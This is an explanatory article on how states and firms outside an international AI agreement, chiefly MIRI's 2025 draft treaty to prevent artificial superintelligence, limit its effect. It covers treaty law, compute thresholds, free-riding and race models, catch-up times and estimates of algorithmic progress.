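# How computing power outside an international AI agreement limits its reach

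## What an international AI agreement binds, and who stands outside it

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) sets rules for developing or using AI within the jurisdictions of the states that accept it, called its parties. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several agreements that would slow or halt work on the most capable systems, because they worry that developers could lose control of these systems or that someone could use them to cause harm on a very large scale. Many of these proposals limit compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Everyone outside an agreement keeps the compute they have and can try to buy, rent or build more, which limits what the agreement can achieve.

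The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published one such draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, under which the United States and China would lead a group of states in preventing artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds ASI with present methods. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The draft is a useful test case even for readers who doubt its premise, because its treaty form and numerical limits show fairly exactly what members would have to do and outsiders would not.

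### The rule on third states

Treaty law is based on consent. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how treaties work, requires parties to perform the treaties they have joined (Article 26). A treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a "third State", one that is not a party, unless that state consents (Article 34). For a duty, the parties must intend the provision to create it, and the third state must accept it expressly and in writing (Article 35). Article 52 voids any treaty obtained through a threat or use of force contrary to the principles of the United Nations Charter, so the parties cannot bind an outside state by threatening war.

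The main practical exception is a binding decision by the UN Security Council. Article 25 of the Charter commits UN members "to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". Almost every state is a UN member, so a binding decision on AI would bind states that had never signed an AI agreement. Strictly speaking, these states did consent, but to the Charter, when they joined the UN. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, which Bruxelles2's *The Charter of the United Nations* reproduces, the Council first determines that a threat to the peace exists and then recommends or decides on measures. The UN's *Repertory of Practice of United Nations Organs* records four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that explicitly invoked Article 25, three of them to stress Iraq's obligation to comply with the Council.

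Unlike Iraq, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so the Council can impose AI limits only on a state that is not one of the five and that none of the five chooses to protect. The five would also have to want such limits. According to a Russian-language report, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the American representative told the Council in September 2026 that the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation. Given those positions, a binding resolution looks unlikely.

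Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty, though more slowly, by becoming customary international law. This happens when states generally follow the rule in the belief that the law requires it. No group of states yet caps AI training, so there is no practice that could become custom.

### Four kinds of outsider

The clearest example of an outsider is a state that never joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), so they did not violate it by acquiring nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might otherwise have been, but they set a stricter standard for their own draft because they think one ASI built by one non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. The NPT can count as a success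 with 191 parties and a handful of holdouts, but an ASI treaty with the same membership would fail by their standard.

A state can also leave, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the NPT and then built nuclear weapons. Once a withdrawal takes effect, the departing state has no more obligations under the treaty than one that never joined, but it may be better prepared because it keeps any equipment and trained people it gained as a member. The MIRI draft therefore calls for twelve months' notice, during which the remaining members may act to remove the departing state's capacity to build ASI.

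The other two kinds of outsider are non-state actors, meaning companies, groups or individuals acting without a government's direction. Treaties of this type place duties on states and bind companies only through national law. A company based in a non-party, whose government has passed no such law, can train a model of any size without breaking a rule. The parties can pressure its government or cut off its supplies, but they have no legal claim on the company for what it does at home.

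A non-state actor hidden inside a party, by contrast, is bound by domestic law. The draft forbids each party to permit prohibited training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and governments have experience turning such promises into domestic law. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed an implementing act in 1998, and its Department of Commerce wrote regulations for American firms. The hidden group is therefore breaking the law, and is outside the agreement only in practice, because the authorities have not found it.

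A party whose own government runs a secret project is bound by the agreement and in breach of it, so it is not an outsider in any of these senses. Scher and colleagues list covert state-backed projects and countries outside the agreement as two threats that could make it fail. The physical problem is much the same in both cases, because a cheating government also needs unmonitored chips.

Taiwan does not fit neatly into this scheme, and it matters especially because it produces most of the world's AI chips. It is not a party to the NPT, but it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The precedent shows that a government can take on duties without becoming a member, though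 only if it agrees to them.

### Compute and how to measure it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train a model by using chips to process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the parameters until the outputs improve. They usually begin with a long run on a general dataset (pre-training) and then adjust the result with shorter runs (post-training). Inference is the use of the finished model without changing its parameters.

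Both activities consist of simple arithmetic in enormous quantity. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The speed of a chip is a separate quantity, the number of FLOP it can perform each second. A common yardstick for speed is the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent (H100e) as 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so that one can add up different makes of chip in a single unit. The two measures connect through a short formula:

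total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic (which roughly doubles their speed) and achieving half of their peak perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second in total. At that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A thousand chips under the same assumptions reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. Limiting the number of chips that anyone may hold without monitoring therefore also limits how large a model they can train in a reasonable time.

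Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but nobody can yet predict those abilities with confidence before training, so they settle for compute as a proxy. Compute is also easier to track than software and data, which can be copied at almost no cost and moved across borders unseen, because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. The chips are specialised and expensive (sixteen H100s sold for around $500,000 in 2025), a frontier developer needs thousands of them, and a small number of factories make them.

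The proxy has weaknesses, which are acknowledged in the draft's own commentary. AI chips are not clearly distinct from other advanced chips, so the draft counts computing capacity rather than relying on product categories. Better training methods also reduce the FLOP that a given capability requires, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year. The draft therefore restricts research into such methods as well as training. A different approach to AI that needed few chips would fall outside a chip-based treaty.

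### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft applies to a group of chips once their combined capacity exceeds 16 H100e, provided that they stand in one place, share connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same task. MIRI compares 16 H100e to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Above that size, and above certain totals of training compute, the duties grow:

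| Quantity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| More than 16 H100e in one cluster | Register the chips and keep them in a declared facility open to inspection |
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP | Report it in advance, with code and data, and obtain approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Any training run above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it |

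Each party would have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find and consolidate its clusters and submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A technical body under it would coordinate monitoring and could adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country.

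The upper limit is low compared with the computing power used to train existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect danger, as a buffer against better methods, and they call all of their numbers best guesses. Inference on existing models could continue. Some of these models are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the parameters and anyone with enough chips can run them. No treaty can recall those files, so the draft includes a separate, lower limit on post-training, meant to stop people from substantially improving the models.

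Article I of the draft allows only parties to own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to ASI without supervision. Under the rule on third states, this clause cannot legally bind non-parties. It limits them through the duties of members, who must not supply them with the chips and must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent ASI development elsewhere. The NPT, by comparison, forbids its nuclear-armed parties to help other states get nuclear weapons but does not require them to support action against a state that is building its own.

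The coalition, meaning the parties acting together, can put pressure on a non-party by withholding things the non-party needs. If the non-party already has enough chips, or can get them from a supplier outside the agreement, a refusal to sell changes little. The draft also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action. Because a non-party has not accepted those clauses, it would keep whatever protection the UN Charter gives it against the use of force.

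### Other designs

Some proposals would allow advanced AI development to continue under restrictions. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in March 2025, would allow development above a compute threshold under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and of their developers' security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would concentrate advanced development in a single multinational consortium and have its member states forbid it everywhere else.

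These differences affect how quickly outsiders become a problem. Under the MIRI draft, members stop advancing their AI from the start, so any outsider with enough compute gains on them. Under the conditional treaty, that happens only if a pause begins. A consortium could in principle stay ahead of outsiders by continuing its own work. All three depend on states' consent, so none could bind a state that did not join.

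### Where matters stood in late 2026

No agreement known to be in force in late November 2026 caps the training of AI models. The nearest thing to a joint American and Chinese framework is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, announced in September together with a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, neither of which mentions a limit on compute. A channel between officials is an early step on MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, some way before negotiated limits on training. Most recently, on 19 November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US,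 China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended that week without a firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A General Assembly committee then approved a Russian-sponsored draft resolution on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, despite American and European objections described in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December, but even if adopted it would be a recommendation, which states may ignore.

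## Why an agreement among some states does not stop the others

Suppose that a group of states did agree to cap AI training, and that every member kept its word. Many people who worry about ASI expect that someone outside the group would build it anyway. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A single dangerous system, built anywhere, harms everyone.
2. The parties slow down or stop.
3. Outsiders have at least as much reason to continue as they had before, and the means to do so.
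4. So an outsider eventually builds the dangerous system, and the agreement has delayed it without preventing it.

MIRI concedes much of this in a reply to critics of its draft treaty. It accepts that partial adoption makes matters worse in one respect, because careful developers slow down while reckless ones continue. It mainly proposes keeping AI chips away from outsiders, but incentives and timing still matter for any outsider that has chips.

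Of the argument's claims, only the claim that one system could harm everyone assumes that AI could cause a global catastrophe. People who expect advanced AI to remain a powerful but controllable tool will reject that claim, and the rest of the argument is much weaker without it. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also help against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, and a few states outside the agreement would do less damage to these aims. An agreement to slow job losses would still protect many workers in member states, although cheap foreign AI services could erode that protection. An agreement between the United States and China not to use AI to undermine each other's nuclear deterrent could work with just those two members. Misuse is an intermediate case. A terrorist could use an outside state's model anywhere in the world, but humanity would probably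 survive the attack, and fewer such models would mean fewer attacks.

The argument is weaker if the outsiders share the catastrophe view, because a government that expected ASI to kill its own population would have little reason to build it. The argument is therefore strongest if the parties are right about the danger and the outsiders do not believe them.

### Free-riding and stable coalitions

A free rider benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. Economists have mostly studied this problem in environmental treaties, using a theory that owes much to Scott Barrett. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) started from the fact that no third party can enforce such treaties, so they must be in each member's own interest. The theory calls a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by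 joining (external stability). *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, explains that a coalition holds together because its members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, so a country that leaves loses something.

Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, works through a simple version with identical countries. Each country's payoff is

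−(b/2)(y − g)² − c × (total emissions of all countries)

where g is the country's own emissions, y is what it would emit if pollution were harmless, b sets how fast the cost of cutting rises, and c is the harm that one unit of emissions does to each country. A country acting alone considers only the harm to itself. In a coalition of m countries, each member considers the harm to all m, and so cuts its emissions by a further (m − 1)c/b.

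A member that leaves no longer pays for this extra cut, which saves it (m − 1)²/2 in units of c²/b. In response, each of the m − 1 remaining members relaxes its own cut by c/b, which costs the leaver m − 1 in the same units. Staying is worthwhile only if the loss is at least as large as the saving:

| Members | Saving from leaving | Loss from leaving | Does a member stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
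| 3 | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |
| 4 | 4.5 | 3 | No |
| 10 | 40.5 | 9 | No |

No coalition of more than three countries is stable, however many countries share the problem. The harm c drops out of the comparison, so greater damage from pollution does not produce a larger coalition. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a less formal treatment, Barrett concludes more pessimistically that cooperation is often harder when countries have the most to gain from it. Large gains call for stiff penalties against free riders, but penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so the threat to impose them is not credible.

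Real treaties often have many more than three members, a mismatch that Harstad says economists call the "Paradox of International Agreements". This is partly because many treaties require little. Barrett notes that every country with a stake in a problem can join a treaty and still contribute too little, because the negotiators set the duties low enough for everyone to accept. Harstad also shows that larger coalitions become possible when members can choose how long their agreement lasts. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for it to return. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, which also hurts the absent country and gives it a reason to join. The number three is therefore not a forecast for AI. But a halt to AI development would require a lot from its members, so the broad membership of undemanding treaties is weak evidence that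 a halt would attract as many.

### A danger that any one actor can release

Emissions add up across countries, so restraint by some of them still helps. According to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, emissions would still fall and welfare would still rise if negotiations among the twenty or so largest emitters split into two or three competing treaties. By contrast, eradicating polio is what economists call a weakest-link problem, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. MIRI thinks the outcome of ASI similarly depends on the least careful developer.

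Simple arithmetic shows how the number of outsiders matters. If each project has its own independent chance p of causing a disaster over some period, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 40%. An agreement that stops eight of them lowers it to about 10%, a large improvement despite the incomplete coverage. But if one of the two remaining projects is reckless and has a 30% chance, the agreement lowers the total only from 56% to 34%. If every project has a 90% chance, which is closer to MIRI's expectations for anyone who builds ASI with present methods, the remaining two still have a 99% chance of causing a disaster, and stopping the other eight achieves almost nothing except delay.

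These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. They would probably use similar methods, so if one developer lost control of its system, others would be more likely to lose control of theirs. If the outcomes were completely dependent, the total risk would equal the risk from the most reckless project. Another project outside the agreement would then add risk only if it were more reckless than all the others, but an agreement that left out the most reckless project would not reduce the risk.

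A free rider on an ASI halt is exposed to the danger it creates, unlike a free rider on a climate treaty, which simply benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how this shared danger affects a race between two firms, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, unrestrained racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Rivals could therefore hold back without a treaty if the technology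 were dangerous enough.

This result is less reassuring about outsiders who are behind. Even in the equilibrium with restraint, a trailing firm always races until it catches up. The risk in the model depends only on the leading firm's capability, so a follower increases its profits by catching up and adds no danger. A non-party could reason in much the same way until it reached the level of capability at which the parties had stopped. Whether it then stopped too would depend on whether it shared their view of the risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's two firms know the risk and agree about it. Restraint is also harder to sustain in their model if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

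*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that choose between racing to ASI and pausing. The choice depends on the gap between their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm uncontrolled ASI would cause, and uncertainty about the technology. Two governments with equally good AI could therefore choose differently if only one expects to keep control of what it builds.

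### How restraint leaks

States outside an agreement can also weaken what its members do. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes trade leakage, in which carbon-intensive industries shift from countries that limit their emissions to countries that do not, whose emissions then rise. Fear of leakage partly explains why the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Canada and Japan then worried about leakage too, and would ratify only with a generous accounting of their carbon "sinks", such as forests, which loosened the terms for the countries that stayed in.

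MIRI expects firms to lobby against an international AI agreement. Firms in member states would bear the cost of compliance, and less careful foreign firms could undercut them, so they would lobby their governments against joining. Firms in states outside the agreement would lobby too, since they could make enormous profits by pushing close to artificial superintelligence but would not have to pay for a catastrophe.

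A member government, or a company that stays in a member state, could secretly move prohibited work to a country that no inspector visits. A few experienced researchers who emigrated could have much the same effect. Secret laboratories would speed up AI research in the outside country. They would also damage trust among the members, because each would wonder which of the others had a laboratory abroad.

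The parties might also leave because they fear being overtaken. In MIRI's scenario, a state rushes to build ASI because it believes it can finish before anyone stops it. Other states would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they have their own chips and doubt that sabotage will succeed, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives two reasons why leaving may be less attractive. If verification reveals a defection quickly, the other side can respond at once, so the first to defect gains little. And the more an agreement reduces the chance of catastrophe, the more a member loses by abandoning it. A non-party's project weakens the second reason, because members have less to lose by leaving an agreement that no longer keeps them safe.

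Monitoring is expensive even when a non-party turns out to be harmless. The burden is heaviest at the start, when few members share the work of watching many outsiders. MIRI thinks this would deter small states most, because the costs are large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence infrastructure. This looks like one of the easier problems to solve, since MIRI also expects the United States and China to lay much of the groundwork early.

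If a state outside the agreement develops a model more capable than any available in the member states, running that model in a member state may be dangerous even if nobody there has trained anything above the limit. The member states would have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

Nobody has yet observed these effects under an AI agreement. Experience with the Kyoto Protocol supports the prediction that members will demand looser terms when a large competitor stays out. The prediction that one state rushing ahead would set off a general race rests only on reasoning about incentives.

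### How much delay partial restraint buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt globally, the next closest developer would catch up "likely in a couple of years". Both estimates are for reaching the point where the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer it would take to get from there to artificial superintelligence.

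A six-month lag produces a six-month delay only if the outsider covers the remaining ground as fast as the leader did. More generally:

time to catch up = lag ÷ outsider's pace relative to the leader's old pace

An outsider that is six months behind when the leader halts, and that slows to half the leader's old pace, needs twelve months to reach the level where the leader stopped. At that pace, it needs another twelve to make the progress the leader would have made in the six months after the halt. The halt therefore delays that later level of AI by eighteen months, from six months after the halt to 24.

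| Outsider's pace | Reaches the frozen frontier | Reaches the level the leader would have had after six months | Delay to that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the leader's | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| One quarter | 24 months | 48 months | 42 months |

If an outsider slows down, the delay keeps growing as it advances beyond the frontier. Its speed after the halt therefore matters at least as much as its initial lag.

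The speed at which a state can catch up can increase during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind it, each with compute that doubles every six months. At the start of a joint pause, the follower would need twelve months of work to reach the frozen frontier. After both sides have paused for 24 months, it would need only 5.7, because it would have far more chips to close the same gap. A state that joins an agreement, complies for two years and then leaves could catch up about twice as fast as one that never stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. In Gan's main example, after about nineteen months the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs more than the two sides gain by cooperating.

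### Whether followers depend on leaders

The main counter-argument is that followers make much of their progress by using what the leaders produce. They read the leaders' papers, study and adapt published models, and buy chips designed in the leading countries. On this view, the followers would slow down too if the leaders stopped, contrary to MIRI's claim that after a halt by one country, the runner-up would "simply catch up and then continue development as before".

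Gan's model shows what such dependence would imply. The follower's monthly progress has two parts:

progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the transfer of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. The follower's own research speeds up as it gains compute and better models. With Gan's values, diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks and diffusion slows, so the follower takes twelve months to make up a six-month lag.

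The 81% is based on judgments rather than measurements. Gan chose the model's values to fit the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time, which are both judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios. A reader who thinks a follower would catch up in seven months can fit the same equation with much less diffusion.

The equation is still useful for separating catching up from moving ahead. Solving it with Gan's values but no diffusion gives a catch-up time of about 20 months instead of 12, so even a complete cut-off of knowledge would add only about eight months at this stage. The effect is larger once the follower draws level, because it then has nobody left to learn from, and its own research moves it forward at about a quarter of the speed the leader had when it stopped there. The model's scale runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering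 to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader that never stops covers this distance in 18 months. If the leader halts at the beginning, the follower reaches the end about 48 months after the halt, according to the same equation. On these assumptions, a halt by the leader alone delays the most capable systems by about two and a half years, far longer than the six-month lag suggests.

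It is hard to tell from existing data whether the assumptions are right. Researchers can measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but a steady lag is consistent with both sides of the dispute. A follower will stay a constant distance behind if it mostly copies, because it cannot copy what does not yet exist, or if it does its own research at the leader's pace. Researchers could tell these two kinds of follower apart only if the leader stopped.

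After a halt, followers can still use the papers and model files that the leaders have already published to reach the level where the leaders stopped. Chips, however, wear out and become obsolete, so a follower that wants to keep growing must obtain more of them. MIRI concedes that better methods developed outside the coalition might eventually cancel its advantage in compute, but thinks that this would take a state with few chips many years. This dependence on chips could last as long as the parties withheld supplies. But a halt on training does not by itself stop chip sales, and if the leaders' chip companies keep exporting, followers can still buy hardware even though they lose a source of ideas.

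### What a delay is worth

Some people would support a partial agreement for the delay alone. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, but they accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. Researchers could use the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the monthly risk of catastrophe at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. This figure again comes from a scenario, but it illustrates how even a temporary halt could help.

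If an outsider overtakes the parties during the halt, the parties' safety research reduces the danger only if the outsider learns of it and applies it. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. The parties would therefore have good reason to share safety methods with the countries they were trying to slow down, as long as those methods did not also help build more capable systems.

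Restraint by one side can also increase the total risk. Gan tests several rules that a leading country might impose on its own developers while the follower races. A cap on the risk that developers may take in any month makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it makes a catastrophe caused by either country more likely overall. The cap slows the leader mostly in the late stages, when AI is already very capable, so the follower catches up at the most dangerous point. Requiring a minimum level of compute for safety research spreads the delay more evenly. The value of a partial slowdown therefore depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts.

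MIRI replies that partial adoption is "not a deal-breaker", because it sees a partial agreement as a step toward a wider one. Members would use the time to bring in more states and deny chips to those that refused. MIRI also warns that this becomes harder the longer governments wait, since better hardware and training methods reduce the number of chips an outsider needs.

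## How much computing power an outsider needs

The number of chips an outsider needs depends on the size of its training run, the time it can wait and the quality of its methods. Rearranging the formula for the size of a run gives the time that the run takes:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved)

Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so it is reasonable to assume they run at 40% of their peak speed. At that rate, one H100, which peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, performs about 10^21 operations a month.

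| H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 750 | 6 weeks | 13 months | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |
| Rental cost at $2.50 per chip-hour | $1.8 million | $18 million | $175 million |

On these assumptions, the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which its ban starts, or two years if they used 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. An outsider with 750 H100s would reach that level in about six weeks. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, that many chips cost about $23 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Renting them for six weeks costs less than a tenth as much.

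The rental price is a rough inference. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e that year, so it paid roughly $2 an hour for each H100e. Hourly prices then rose by about 30% in early 2026. A small customer without a long contract would probably pay more than $2.50 an hour.

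These figures also cover only the final training run. A developer needs more computing power for experiments and failed attempts. The formula also assumes that all the chips work well together, which is harder to achieve when they are in different places and connected over the internet.

### The distance to the frontier

Nobody outside the leading companies knows exactly how much compute their newest models took to train. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware used or from the size of the model and its dataset. When it knows neither, it infers the compute from benchmark scores, which is much less reliable.

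If OpenAI had put a tenth of its total capacity of 1.7 million H100e into one training run for three months, the run would have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider with 10,000 H100s would need more than four years to match it. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If the leading developers halted, the amount of compute an outsider needs to match them would stop growing.

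Useful models need far less. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An outsider with 10,000 H100s could complete either training run in about two weeks, and one with 750 would need five or six months. Either outsider would also need data and skill, which the formula leaves out.

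### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. The term usually covers better training data as well as better algorithms. Researchers express it as a yearly factor. If the factor is three, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with a third of the FLOP. Estimates of the factor differ widely.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, arrived at about threefold a year from language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's errors from its size and its data:

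loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. The researchers let each parameter and each piece of data count for more over time, then estimated the rates of improvement that best fit the historical record. Their approach assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers accepts that this is false and reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

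The second estimate, about sixfold a year, comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and then related each model's position to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Only three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data, with four models in each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result depends heavily on k. Taken separately, the three families give factors of four,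 five and twenty, and the full range of uncertainty runs from no progress to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

The highest estimate measures something slightly different. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly developers reproduce a capability with less compute after somebody first reaches it. Scher divided a published index of model performance into levels and identified the models that set a new record for low training compute at each level between 2023 and 2025. He then fitted a line through the records at each level. The median slope corresponds to a sixteenfold reduction in training compute a year, and a weighted average to nearly sixtyfold.

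Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can train on the outputs of the model it wants to match. Ho and Denain's main calculation leaves out models trained this way, known as distilled models, while Scher includes them because real followers use them. His estimate also covers post-training, which the threefold estimate does not.

In Scher's main analysis, the estimated yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance ranges from about twofold at one level to almost 30,000-fold at another. A critic in the discussion of Scher's post called the method unreliable because of this range, and also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Even so, the critic's forecast for one level of performance implied a reduction of about thirteenfold in a year, which is fairly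 close to Scher's overall expectation of twentyfold. Scher gave an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 200.

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over time. Suppose that some capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, which means ten months on 10,000 H100s. Three years later, an outsider would need:

| Yearly improvement | Reduction after three years | FLOP needed | H100s for a ten-month run |
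|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 370 |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 46 |
| 16-fold | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 2 or 3 |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |

The run would still exceed the threshold for the MIRI draft's training ban only at the threefold rate. At the sixtyfold rate, one chip could do the work in about two weeks. This is hard to believe, and Scher does not predict it. His data cover about two years in which companies competed intensely to copy one another, and they may already have made the easiest efficiency gains.

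Individual models do show that rapid reductions are possible. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performs better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of roughly fortyfold a year. But it reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute it uses in inference offsets some of the saving in training. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may be easy to match with a smaller model, because Scher's critic says xAI used a great deal of compute on the Grok models to make up for inefficient methods.

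An outsider with few chips also has a reason to wait before it starts training. Sixteen H100s take 60 months to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. If methods improve sixfold a year, their owner finishes soonest by waiting about fifteen months and then training for under seven, reaching the same capability in less than two years. This works only if somebody else keeps improving the methods and publishes them.

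Hardware improves too, but much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 30% a year, which roughly halves the cost of a run in three years.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

The table assumes that better methods help everyone equally, but some methods may work well only in large runs, and developers may need large experiments to discover them. Either limitation would make the outlook less alarming for a coalition that controls most of the world's chips.

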